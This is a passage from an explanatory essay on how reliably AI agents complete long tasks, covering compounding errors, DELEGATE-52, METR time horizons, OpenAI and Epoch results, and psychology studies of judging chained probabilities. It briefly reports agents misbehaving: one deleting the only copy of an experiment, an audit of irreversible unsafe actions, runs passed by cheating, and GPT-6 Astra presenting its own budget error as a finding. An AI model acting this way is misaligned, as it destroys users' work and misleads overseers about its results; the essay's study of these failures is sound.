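The jump from 3.0% to 40.4% doesn't prove that errors cause further errors, because an agent on a hard task will make many errors close together even if none of them causes the next. Sinha and colleagues avoided this problem in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* by deliberately inserting errors. They gave each model a plan and a list of numbers, and the model only had to look up the right numbers and keep a running total, so step 100 was no harder than step 1. They judged each addition separately, whether or not the previous total was right.

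As reported earlier, the planted errors made models less accurate unless the models reasoned at length before answering. If the same is true of recent agents, which mostly reason this way, their strings of errors probably arise because the task was hard to begin with or because the first error made the next steps harder, rather than because the agents imitate their own mistakes. For instance, after an agent installs the wrong version of a program, one command after another will fail.

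In the same experiments, some small models were almost perfect on a single turn, but larger models kept an accurate total for many more turns. A one-turn test would not have shown this difference.

An outside checker could interrupt a chain of errors, but leading models are poor at finding where a run first went wrong. The best of six found the first mistake in 26.8% of failed software runs and 32.3% of failed terminal runs, and all six did worse on longer runs. A small model trained for this purpose did better. When it chose the most promising of several attempts at each task, success on a test of terminal work rose from 81.8% to 90.2%, although the agent's own error rate stayed the same. The user pays for the extra attempts, and the method doesn't suit tasks such as sending an email, where every attempt has real consequences.

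Some serious errors don't lower the success rate. In one run, an agent ran out of disk space, deleted the only copy of a long experiment, and still passed its task. An audit of the runs found 65 unsafe actions, three quarters of them irreversible.

### Twenty edits to one document

DELEGATE-52, a benchmark by Laban and colleagues, tests models on documents from 52 fields, including accounting, crystallography and music notation. In each of ten rounds, the model makes an edit and then reverses it, for a total of twenty interactions. By the end, the three best models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT 5.4) had lost or corrupted an average of 25% of the content, and the average for all 19 models was 50%.

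In DELEGATE-52, each interaction takes place in a fresh session, and the model sees the document only as the previous session left it. If one session drops a line from a charity's ledger, the model has no original to check against in the next. It can almost never recover from such errors, so DELEGATE-52 comes closer than most tests to the chain of uncorrected steps that the product rule describes.

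The 25% average hides large differences between fields. Of the 19 models, 17 preserved Python code almost perfectly. They did much worse in most other fields, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best overall, kept 98% or more of the content in only 11 of the 52 fields. A programmer and a bookkeeper who delegated the same number of edits could reasonably form opposite views of the same model.

Document size also affected the scores, and its effect grew with each round. The table gives GPT 5.4's scores out of 100.

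| Size of document | After 2 interactions | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1,000 tokens | 97.3 | 95.9 | 91.4 |
| About 4,000 tokens | 94.1 | 83.1 | 79.0 |
| About 10,000 tokens | 90.1 | 72.2 | 59.9 |

The gap between scores on the smallest and largest documents grew from 7 points after one edit and its reversal to more than 31 points after ten rounds. The effect of irrelevant files also grew over the rounds. Removing them from the context barely changed GPT 5.4's score at first, but raised its final score from 71.5 to 77.8.

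A user of a commercial agent might see less damage. In the main experiment, the models had no tools and had to write out the edited files themselves, whereas an agent with tools can change one line and leave the rest alone. But when Laban and colleagues gave four models tools for reading files, writing them and running code, their final scores fell by 6 points on average, and GPT 5.4's fell by 3. The researchers describe their set-up as basic, though, and a better one might well improve the results. The final scores also include damage from undoing every edit, which users rarely ask for.

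Laban and colleagues warn that results after two interactions do not always predict results after twenty, and they cite the divergence between GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 described earlier. In their published scores, however, the models rank in nearly the same order after two interactions as after twenty. The rank correlation is about 0.97, where 1 would mean an identical order.

The early scores are much less useful for choosing between good models or predicting how much of a document will survive. Six models scored between 90.8 and 92.7 after two interactions (an edit and its reversal), but their final scores ranged from 48.3 to 66.1.

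### How METR estimates time horizons

METR's tasks vary much more in length, from a few minutes to many hours, but the long tasks are not extended versions of the short ones. Most involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program can check the result.

METR usually measures the length of a task by paying skilled people to attempt it and taking the geometric mean of the successful times, which limits the influence of a few very slow attempts. These people have about five years' relevant experience on average but don't know the project. A two-hour task is therefore one that would take a new colleague or a freelancer two hours, and somebody who already knew the code might finish much sooner. Where METR has no reliable human times, it uses expert estimates or times from its quality checks.

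METR then runs the agent six times on each task and fits a curve to the results. In the notation used earlier, with t for the length of the task and T for the 50% time horizon, the curve is

P = 1 / (1 + (t/T)^b)

The number b sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. If b is 1, an agent with a two-hour horizon has a 67% chance of completing a one-hour task and a 33% chance of completing a four-hour task.

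Every run has a limit on time and tokens. An agent that reaches either limit fails even if it has made no mistake, and this is more likely on longer tasks because they need more steps. If the limits were too low, these failures could look like compounding errors. METR therefore checks whether the agent had enough tokens. Its reviewers also look for runs that the agent passed by cheating, and correct the scores.

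The estimates have risen quickly in the past year and become less precise. Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR, reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of about five hours and that Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had one of about 12 hours. But the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 was 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was wide because METR had few very long tasks, it had often estimated their human times rather than measured them, and the model was close to solving the whole set.

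METR published its newest results on 20 November 2026 in a post by Kinniment and colleagues, who warn in the title that capabilities are "getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. It puts the doubling time for task length at roughly 3.6 months, about half the seven months that METR found in its original study. In January, Cotra expected the longest time horizon to reach about 24 hours by the end of the year and gave only a one-in-five chance that it would pass 40 hours.

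These horizons apply to work that a program can check. The November update also included tasks that call for judgment, and the models did worse on them. One task was to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reports. The best recent models still rated "borderline above the bar" on this kind of work, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. METR had earlier found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their success rates drop substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic checks.

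### Doubts about the estimates

METR's method treats the human time for each task as exactly known. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous blog post, reworks the analysis to allow for uncertainty in those times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the calculation, but the horizons were much less stable. If METR's human times were all too high or too low by as much as people typically differ in how fast they work, the horizons would be wrong by a factor of 2.3, so a horizon of 40 hours could really be 17 hours or 92.

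METR also leaves out failed human attempts, which makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. Counting the failures raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. Any of these errors would affect old and new models alike, so the trend is more reliable than the individual figures. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR assigned its strongest people to the hardest tasks, which would make the human times for those tasks misleadingly short and might change the trend.

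Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questions whether the time a task takes a human is a good measure of its difficulty for an AI. METR fits its curve on the assumption that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for an AI by the same amount. Fithian dropped that assumption and estimated the relationship from the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Difficulty rose steadily with human time over most of the range, but hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes.

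Improving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than improving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the rapid early growth in time horizons may have come from models passing through this easier range. Fithian's revised horizons also predicted held-out results better.

The flat stretch is hard to reconcile with simple compounding. Under Ord's half-life model, an agent with a one-hour half-life should complete 98% of two-minute tasks and 71% of half-hour tasks. If tasks of both lengths are about equally hard for an AI, a task can take a person fifteen times as long without giving the agent many more chances to fail. The short and long tasks may also differ in kind, since METR drew many of its short ones from a separate collection.

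### Evidence for and against simple compounding

DELEGATE-52 allows a more direct check, because Laban and colleagues recorded when the damage occurred. Average scores fell smoothly, but models typically kept an individual document almost intact for several rounds and then lost 10 to 30 points or more in a single round. Laban and colleagues call a loss of at least 10 points in one round a critical failure, and these failures account for about 80% of all the damage.

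To test for a constant hazard, the table compares the actual share of runs that had no critical failure with the share expected if every later round had the same rate of critical failures as the first.

| Model | | 1 round | 3 rounds | 5 rounds | 7 rounds | 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5 | Constant hazard | 85% | 62% | 45% | 32% | 20% |
| | Observed | 85% | 58% | 43% | 36% | 29% |
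| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Constant hazard | 94% | 82% | 71% | 62% | 51% |
| | Observed | 94% | 84% | 73% | 66% | 62% |
| GPT 5.4 | Constant hazard | 86% | 64% | 47% | 35% | 22% |
| | Observed | 86% | 70% | 58% | 52% | 45% |

For GPT 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, simple compounding is a good approximation for about seven rounds, then underestimates how many runs survive. For GPT 5.4, the underestimate begins much earlier, and by the tenth round twice as many runs have survived as compounding predicts. GPT 5.4's failure rate among surviving runs fell from 13.9% in the first round to an average of about 4.7% over the last three.

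As with the easy and hard jobs above, this decline probably reflects differences in difficulty between documents rather than the models improving during a run. Most documents also had fewer than ten different edits, and the later rounds repeated edits that the model had already completed. Even so, damage kept accumulating when Laban and colleagues extended the test to 100 interactions. GPT 5.4 lost about 13 points between the 10th and 50th interactions, and another 7 or 8 by the 100th.

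The APIFlow-Bench results are much harder to reconcile with the product rule, but they are weaker evidence against it because the agents didn't have to complete all twenty subtasks. A fairer test would grade every subtask both alone and in the chain. The labelled runs directly contradict the assumption that errors are independent, but they are consistent with long tasks failing more often, because a longer run still gives an agent more opportunities to make its first mistake.

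In the tests that allow a comparison over the full length, the product rule usually predicted too many failures. In DELEGATE-52, all 19 models ended with higher scores than compounding their first-round scores over ten rounds would predict. The clearest exception was the simpler models in Sinha and colleagues' experiments, whose accuracy fell as the run went on. Multiplying out an agent's success rate on short tasks is therefore more likely to underrate the agent on long ones than to overrate it, provided that the short-task rate is accurate and the work is similar.

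The rule works best where nothing alerts the agent to its mistakes, as in the early rounds of document editing, and worst where tests catch them, as in software repair. In the invoice job, the agent can notice some mistakes but not others. An unmatched payment can alert it to a misread amount, but if it skips an unpaid invoice, no payment is left over to reveal the omission.

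## Success rates on long tasks in real work

Most benchmarks contain only tasks that a program can grade. The tasks people give agents at work are often vaguer, and nobody checks beforehand that they can be done. OpenAI has published the most detailed figures on how agents perform on such tasks, drawn from the work its own researchers give to coding agents.

### OpenAI's figures on its researchers' tasks

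OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026) estimates how often these agents finished a task without human intervention. It groups the tasks by the estimated time a person would need to do them. The table gives the success rates from EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
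| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success rates differed more by kind of work than by task length. From 1 August to 18 October, agents succeeded on an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for inference and serving, the software that runs a finished model for its users. The gap was 54 percentage points, compared with 11 between the two task lengths in October.

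Success also fell more slowly with task length than a constant hazard would predict. If a typical task in the longer group takes twice as long as one in the shorter group, Ord's half-life model predicts a drop from 46% to 21%, but OpenAI's estimate for the longer group was 35%. In the Weibull model, the two October rates give a k of about 0.44, and the March rates give 0.47. Both values lie between Hamilton's for agents (around 0.6) and for people (0.37). The agents may have been recovering from errors, but a mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce the same pattern, and OpenAI's tasks clearly varied in difficulty.

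OpenAI's September report, which has the same main title, explains how the company judged success. An AI agent classified each task as a success or a failure, and OpenAI left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. The company updated its method for the November report, so the figures in the two reports don't form a single series.

Leaving out uncertain cases can matter a great deal. If a third of all tasks had no clear outcome and 46% of the rest succeeded, the success rate for all tasks could be anywhere from 31% to 64%.

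The classifier can also be wrong. If it mislabeled a tenth of the successes and a tenth of the failures, it would report 25% when the true rate was 19%, and 79% when the true rate was 86%. Near 50%, the two kinds of mistake almost cancel out. But its mistakes are unlikely to be random, because the classifier and the researcher would probably both miss a silent error. If an agent's code looks finished but breaks a month later, both may already have counted it as a success.

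An agent that needs help can still be useful. In the September data, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks from the previous six months had involved at least one intervention. If that were still true in October, an unaided success rate of 35% would mean that over 70% of these tasks succeeded with or without help.

OpenAI's researchers evidently value agents that often fail. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the company asked 101 people what they would hypothetically trade for three months of access to the best agents, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. Researchers interviewed for the report still criticized the agents' research judgment and complained of "AI slop". But at the busiest point of a typical day, over two thirds of researchers have four or more agents working in parallel, so one failed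 attempt may matter little if they notice it. The owner of the small firm, however, gets a single invoice report and may not be able to tell that it is wrong.

### How people's choices affect the rates

A researcher who has watched agents fail at serving code may stop delegating it, which will raise the recorded success rate even if the model hasn't changed. Based on OpenAI's figures, a team that delegated only serving code would record a success rate of 25%. If monitoring later made up 39% of its tasks, its rate would rise to 46% with the same agents.

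That example is artificial, because the 79% and 25% cover tasks of all lengths. But delegation at OpenAI shifted in this direction. Between January and August, the agents' output grew in every category of research work, and the September report highlights technical help and monitoring runs. OpenAI cautioned in November that researchers may have changed what they assigned to agents, so the rise from 23% to 46% may not be due only to better models.

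People's choices of task can also hide an improvement. As agents get better, users try them on harder work, so a much better model could have the same success rate as its predecessor. OpenAI found that its researchers were delegating longer and more high-level tasks, and Johnston and colleagues found the same shift towards long tasks among Codex users. Sorting tasks by length removes only part of this effect, since a three-hour task in October may be harder than a three-hour task in March. The published rates don't show which effect was larger.

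Success rates on delegated work don't measure how well agents would do the work people keep for themselves. High-level planning was still a minimal part of what OpenAI's agents produced in August. If researchers kept this planning for themselves because they expected agents to do it badly, the agents' success rate on all research work would be lower than their rate on delegated work.

### Tests on a fixed set of real tasks

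An evaluator can avoid this problem by choosing the tasks before seeing how the agents perform. Epoch AI, a research organization that studies AI trends, chose tasks this way from its staff's regular work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. It graded the results by the standards it applies to employees.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models in the October round, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the grading criteria. But if an employee had submitted the work, Epoch would have rejected every piece or asked for revisions. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), published in November, reports results for six models, including the newer Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. None of the six met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

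An agent can score 65% and still produce no acceptable work, for the same reason that it can have a high per-step success rate and a low end-to-end one. If a task had ten criteria and an agent had an independent 65% chance of meeting each, it would meet all ten only 1.3% of the time. The criteria probably also differed in difficulty. Hong and colleagues note that models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that someone could run.

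One of the failures shows how an early mistake can end up in the final result. While running a pilot experiment on other AI models, GPT-6 Astra set their token budget too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It noticed the missing answers but reported them as an important finding about the models' abilities. A reader who saw only the write-up could easily have believed that finding.

Epoch's test has its own selection effect. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and the staff now partly automate that work. Agents will keep failing a test that drops tasks once they can do them, however much they improve. A fair comparison would also require knowing how often employees' own first drafts pass.

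The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on complete, real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. An agent succeeds on a project if human judges decide its work is at least as good as a paid professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 succeeded on 15.8% of projects, compared with 2.5% for the best agent when the index was released. The newer models also had better supporting software, which may explain part of the gain. Anthropic has since released stronger models than Fable 5, so the current rate is probably higher.

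### Naam's comparison with benchmarks

These rates are far lower than a reader of METR's time horizons might expect. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) tried to measure the gap using OpenAI's November data and internal data that Google published in the model card for Gemini 4 Argon. A model card is a developer's description of a model and its test results.

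To estimate time horizons from benchmarks, Naam converted models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks, into METR-style time horizons. At 80% success, his estimates for comparable models were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. He also compared the internal data with *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, and found ratios of 111 and 114.

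A separate estimate put the 80% horizon of the best models on 1 September at 26.7 hours, meaning they would succeed four times in five on tasks that take a person that long. Naam says this is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which implies internal 80% horizons of only about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

Such a short 80% horizon can be consistent with a 46% success rate on tasks of two to four hours if success changes slowly with task length, because shortening the tasks then raises the success rate only slowly. A Weibull curve through OpenAI's two October rates gives a 50% horizon of a little over two hours and an 80% horizon of about ten minutes, taking the geometric means of each group's limits (2.8 and 5.7 hours) as typical task lengths. With a constant hazard and the same 46% success rate on the shorter group, the 80% horizon would be about 50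 minutes.

The size of the gap therefore depends on the success rate used to measure it. The working-week horizon reported for recent models such as GPT-6 Astra is about 18 times OpenAI's internal horizon at 50% success, a large gap but smaller than 33-fold.

### Objections to the comparison

One of the three objections Naam responds to is that the ECI may be a poor basis for estimating time horizons. It combines different abilities, and a model can be better at some than others. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives the model a score of 166 overall, 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering. METR's tasks are mostly technical computer work, so a horizon based on the overall score could be too long.

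A two-point difference is unlikely to explain a 33-fold gap, because the overall scores of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, two models of similar ability, also differ by two points. The gap remains without the index. If the 50% horizon is a 40-hour working week and k is 0.6, the 80% horizon is about six hours, which is 30 times OpenAI's 12 minutes.

The 133-fold ratio is much less convincing. With the same k, an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours would imply a 50% horizon of about 177 hours, or more than four working weeks. This is far longer than the horizon reported for METR's tasks, so the estimate for 1 September is probably too high.

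The second objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. Naam used little of Anthropic's data because the company has not published comparable figures. The Rundown AI reports that Anthropic estimates Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude "leads" a task when it completes most of it from a broad prompt under human supervision. The estimate does not measure how often Claude succeeds, and it relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

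METR also studied Anthropic and found that its models' scores on clearly defined tasks were improving at 1.9 times their historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). It judged that help from AI probably explained most of the acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes that Anthropic seems to have passed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, although she had not seen the parts of METR's report that Anthropic redacted. But faster progress on clearly defined tasks doesn't establish that Anthropic's agents are more reliable on messy work. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied in Epoch's October test, and Fable 5.2 also fell short of the employee standard in November.

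Even if Anthropic had better agents than OpenAI, the gap between benchmark horizons and internal results at OpenAI would remain. Naam compares each company's internal results with the benchmark horizons of comparable models, so better agents at another company would only limit how widely his conclusion applies.

The third objection, that some tasks may be impossible, is harder to dismiss. A researcher may ask an agent to fix a fault in a system it can't access, or to make a wrong idea work. METR's tasks are much less likely to be impossible, because a person has completed most of them. If 20% of the tasks at OpenAI were impossible, even a perfect agent could succeed on at most 80%.

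Impossible tasks could greatly affect the 80% horizon. The table applies the same Weibull method to OpenAI's October rates after removing an assumed share of such tasks.

| Share of tasks that are impossible | 50% horizon on the rest | 80% horizon on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.2 hours | 10 minutes |
| 10% | 3.0 hours | 18 minutes |
| 20% | 4.2 hours | 35 minutes |

If a fifth of the tasks were impossible, the 33-fold gap at 80% success would shrink to about ninefold, and the 18-fold gap at 50% to about tenfold. Impossible tasks could account for much of the difference, but they would have to be very common to account for all of it. If OpenAI's 79% success rate is right, at most 21% of the monitoring tasks can be impossible. Most of these calculations extend the curve to tasks much shorter than two hours, so the 80% horizons are very rough.

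Some of the remaining gap may come from how people estimate task length. METR's hours are the time a skilled newcomer to a project would need. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who already knows the code, a task it rates at three hours would take a newcomer longer, and its internal horizons would be longer on METR's scale.

The rest probably reflects real differences in the work. METR expects time horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks, so a tenfold or even 33-fold gap doesn't mean its measurements are wrong. But Naam is right that a time horizon measured on benchmark tasks is a bad forecast of how long a job an agent can be trusted with at work. Someone who read that agents can do a week's work and gave one a week-long research project would be relying on that forecast.

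Naam's claim that the gap is growing has weaker support. He finds that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend or *AI 2027* would predict. From March to October, however, the Weibull estimate of the 50% horizon rose from about 35 minutes to a little over two hours, doubling roughly every 3.7 months, nearly the same as the 3.6 months reported for METR's tasks. The 80% horizon doubled about every 4.3 months. Either doubling time could be too high or too low if researchers changed which tasks they delegated. To tell whether the agents improved or researchers chose more suitable tasks, OpenAI would have to test its old and new models on the same sample of researchers' tasks.

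## Psychology experiments on judging chains of chances

The owner of the small firm has never seen a success rate for agents and has to guess how often the invoice job will come out right. Psychologists have found, in decades of experiments with marbles, spinners, contraceptives and spreadsheets, that people are bad at combining chances. This is one reason to expect the owner's guess to be too high, but some of the common mistakes would make a long task look less likely to succeed than it is. None of the experiments below involved AI.

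### Seven draws in a row

Bar-Hillel (1973), in *On the subjective probability of compound events*, had people choose between gambles on a single event and gambles on a series of events. Tversky and Kahneman (1973) describe one of the choices in *Judgment Under Uncertainty*. In the simple gamble, a player draws one marble from a bag that is half red and half white, and wins if it is red. In the other, the player draws seven times from a bag that is 90% red, putting the marble back each time, and wins only if all seven are red. A significant majority preferred the seven draws, even though the chance of seven reds is 0.9⁷, or about 48%, slightly worse than the 50% chance in the simple gamble.

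A third gamble makes it unlikely that people just enjoy a longer game. The player again draws seven times, but from a bag that is only 10% red, and wins if at least one marble is red. The chance of winning is 1 − 0.9⁷, or about 52%, yet people preferred the single draw at 50%. So they overrated a conjunctive event, in which every draw has to succeed, and underrated a disjunctive event, in which one success is enough.

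The choice between the 48% and 50% gambles shows that people overestimated the chance of seven reds, but not by how much. Someone who put it at 51% would choose the same gamble as someone who put it at 90%.

Tversky and Kahneman explain both preferences by anchoring. People start from a number they already have, here the 90% or 10% chance of a single red marble, and adjust it towards the answer, but not far enough. In another demonstration, students had five seconds to estimate a product. The median estimate was 2,250 among those who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and 512 among those who saw the same numbers in ascending order. The correct answer is 40,320. The students had apparently multiplied the first few numbers and then extrapolated too little.

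People who adjust too little from their starting number underestimate a product of large numbers and overestimate a product of chances. If the owner of the firm knew that the agent gets 95% of steps right, but adjusted only halfway from 95% to the correct answer of 36%, the owner would expect a twenty-step job to succeed about 65% of the time. The halfway point is only an illustration, because the anchoring account includes no figure for how far people adjust.

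Tversky and Kahneman apply the account to planning. A new product succeeds only if each of a series of events occurs, so people who overestimate the chance that all of them will occur will be too optimistic about the product's success. The same bias makes people underestimate the chance that a complex system, such as a nuclear reactor, will fail because one of its many parts fails.

In *Judging Unlikely Conjunctions*, Fischhoff (1985) measured how large the overestimates are. Volunteers, most of them probably students, looked at sets of three spinners, each with a black sector, and estimated the chance that all three arrows would stop on black. The true chance was 12.5%, 1.6% or 0.2%, depending on the set. The chance that all three stop on black can't be higher than the chance that the least likely one does, but only 22% of the volunteers kept to this limit for all twelve sets.

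Fischhoff then separated the 45% of participants who broke the limit at most twice from the 27% who broke it at least ten times. The first group's estimates averaged 6.8% and the second group's averaged 34%, compared with a true average of 4.8%. Both groups judged single spinners about equally well, so the difference came from how they combined the chances. Even the first group overestimated the rarest outcome at least fivefold.

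### Experience with the parts

People in the spinner and marble experiments had no chance to learn. A regular user of an agent sees it take many steps, and might get better at judging its chances on long tasks. *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities* (Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny, 2013) tested whether people judge the probability of a combined event more accurately when they know the probabilities of its parts better.

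In their first experiment, 29 students in Basel watched a computer draw marbles from five boxes. Each box held solid-coloured and striped marbles, and the solid-coloured share ranged from 20% to 95% across the boxes. After 40 draws from each box, the students estimated the chance of drawing a particular kind of marble from one box, and the chance of drawing a particular pair, one from each of two boxes. They then watched another 40 draws per box and made the estimates again. Most of the students had taken at least one statistics course, and the researchers paid them more for accurate answers.

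The extra experience improved the estimates for single boxes. It also made the students better at ranking pairs by likelihood, with the correlation between estimated and true chances rising from 0.41 to 0.62. But it hardly reduced the overestimation for pairs, which averaged 18 percentage points at first and 17 after the second round. Users of agents might similarly learn which of two jobs is riskier but still misjudge how risky each one is.

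In the second experiment, 41 students saw 100 draws from each of four boxes and estimated the share of coloured marbles in each. For about half the students, the computer then displayed their own estimates on the boxes while they judged the pairs, so they didn't have to remember them. These students overestimated the pairs by 8 points on average, compared with 20 points for the others. Part of the error therefore came from having to remember the estimates while combining them.

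The display did not help everyone. By the last round, 8 of the 20 students who had it almost never rated a pair as more likely than one of its parts, while 6 did so more than 90% of the time. Nilsson and colleagues conclude that some people know the multiplication rule and use it when they can, while others combine chances differently.

The two boxes most like a reliable agent each held 95% solid marbles. In the first experiment, the students' average estimates for these boxes were 83% and 82%. The true chance of drawing a solid marble from both is 90%. A student who multiplied the two estimates would have answered 68%, and one who averaged them would have answered about 83%, both too low. With more such boxes, the averaged answer would stay at about 83%, while the true chance would fall to 81% for four boxes and 36% for twenty. A user who slightly underrates an agent's single steps and averages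 them in this way could therefore underrate the agent on very short jobs and greatly overrate it on long ones.

### Risks that build up over time

Many real risks are small on any one occasion but add up over the years. In the cumulative-risk experiments, researchers state the chance of harm in one year and ask for the chance over a longer period. *Understanding cumulative risk* (McCloy, Byrne and Johnson-Laird, 2010) gives the example of two drugs with a harmful side effect, one with a yearly risk of 1% and the other 3%. The difference may seem negligible, but over ten years the risks are 10% and 26%.

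Shaklee and Fischhoff (1990), in *The Psychology of Contraceptive Surprises*, asked participants about the chance of avoiding pregnancy with different contraceptives. According to McCloy and colleagues, only half realized that this chance falls the longer a couple relies on the method. The others thought it stayed the same, rose, or went up and down. Those who realized that it falls often underestimated how fast.

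Doyle (1997) asked similar questions about contraceptives and natural disasters. In one disaster question, a house had a 0.5% chance of being hit in a given year, and participants estimated its chance of escaping damage over periods of up to 50 years. The share of participants who failed to see that the chance of staying safe falls over longer periods was 50% for contraceptives and 25% for disasters. Most of them either gave the one-year figure for every period or thought the chance would rise.

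The participants who did see the decline tended to make the opposite mistake. Some subtracted a fixed amount for each period, and others multiplied the yearly risk by the number of years and subtracted the result from 100%. Both methods make the chance of staying safe fall too fast. Only two participants used the correct method. When Doyle asked for the chance of at least one disaster or pregnancy, the most common method was the same multiplication, and some people arrived at risks above 100%.

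Adding up risks works well while the total is small. For the house, it gives a 25% chance of damage in 50 years, close to the correct 22%. It fails badly when the total approaches 100%. In the table, two people know an agent's per-step success rate, but each makes one of these mistakes. One adds up the error rates, and the other assumes that the whole job is as likely to succeed as a single step.

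| Per-step success rate and length | Product rule | Adds up the error rates | Gives the per-step rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9%, 100 steps | 90% | 90% | 99.9% |
| 99%, 20 steps | 82% | 80% | 99% |
| 99%, 100 steps | 37% | 0% | 99% |
| 95%, 20 steps | 36% | 0% | 95% |

A survey average could hide both mistakes. If half the people asked about the last job expected 0% and half expected 95%, the average would be about 48%. That looks like a modest overestimate of the correct 36%, although nobody's answer was close to it.

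The usual summary of this research is that people underestimate cumulative risk. Knäuper, Kornik and colleagues (2005), in *Motivation Influences the Underestimation of Cumulative Risk*, write that people typically do so, and suggest that motivation contributes to this as well as faulty methods of judgment. However, Doyle's results show that people who attempt a calculation often overestimate the risk.

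Ela (2017), summarizing earlier research, reports that young adults overestimate the chance of pregnancy from having unprotected sex once but underestimate the chance from having it repeatedly. Correcting only the estimate for a single occasion could make the other estimate worse, because people who learn that one occasion is less risky than they thought might lower their estimate for repeated occasions too.

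### Errors in spreadsheets

A spreadsheet is closer to an agent's task than a bag of marbles is, because it contains a chain of calculations in which one wrong cell can spoil the final figure. In the first of two experiments in *Reducing Overconfidence in Spreadsheet Development* (Panko, 2003), business students built a two-year income forecast for a company and then estimated the chance that they had made an error. The 35 students who worked alone put it at 18% on average, but 86% of them had made at least one error.

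Groups of three expected errors in 13% of cases and made them in 27%. They were better calibrated mainly because they made fewer errors, not because they were less confident.

That experiment shows overconfidence but not its cause, since the students may have thought they made very few mistakes per cell. In the second experiment, Panko asked 55 students about single cells as well. They built two spreadsheets, a longer version of the income forecast (42 cells in the model solution) and a bid to build a wall (25 cells). On average, the students guessed they would make an error in 12.5% of cells.

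By the product rule, that guess implies a 99.6% chance of at least one error in the forecast and a 96.5% chance in the bid. But students who had received no warning put the chances at 40% and 34% before starting work. Those whom Panko had told how often earlier students failed put them at 60% and 53%, still far below what their own guesses about cells implied. Panko suggests that this inconsistency may be the underlying cause of their overconfidence.

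But the guess of 12.5% for cells was much too high. Panko's *Spreadsheet Errors* (2008) lists an experiment in which 102 undergraduates each built one spreadsheet. They made errors in 2.2% of cells, and 35% of the spreadsheets were wrong. The task appears to have been the same wall bid. At 2.2% per cell, the product rule predicts errors in 43% of 25-cell spreadsheets, which is reasonably close to the observed 35%. *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (2016) gives an average error rate of 3.9% per cell across many studies.

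The students' estimate for the wall bid was more accurate because they didn't multiply. Panko told the warned group that 40% of earlier students had got the bid wrong. The unwarned group's direct estimate was 34%, while multiplying out their guess about individual cells would have given 96.5%. For the income forecast, which 80% of earlier students had got wrong, the direct estimate of 40% was much too low, and multiplying would have brought it closer to the truth. Because multiplying would have hurt in one task and helped in the other, an inconsistency between the two kinds of estimate isn't enough to tell which is wrong.

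Panko compares the expected error rates with the 93% of unwarned students who got at least one of the two spreadsheets wrong. This exaggerates the gap, because the students estimated the chance of an error in each spreadsheet separately. The past failure rates, 80% for the forecast and 40% for the wall, are a fairer comparison. They still show clear overconfidence about the forecast but little about the wall.

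Two other results are relevant to people who delegate work. After finishing, the unwarned students put the chance of an error at 31% for themselves and 23% for other students. So they were at least as confident in other people's work as in their own, although students in the first experiment had trusted their own work more. Students also grew more confident as they worked. Across both groups, the expected chance of an error fell from 49% before the task to 38% after it. Panko attributes this to people catching some of their mistakes and concluding that they are good at catching them. A user who watches an agent correct itself might likewise conclude that the agent is good at catching mistakes, but these experiments did not involve agents.

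*Thinking is Bad* (Panko, 2008) describes more directly how people fail to multiply probabilities. It claims that many people who are told that 5% of formulas contain an error believe the whole spreadsheet has only a 15% or 20% chance of containing one. The true chance is 40% with ten formulas and over 99% with a hundred. Panko cites no experiment showing that people believe this, so the claim is weaker evidence than the students' answers.

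### Averaging, the weakest link and noise

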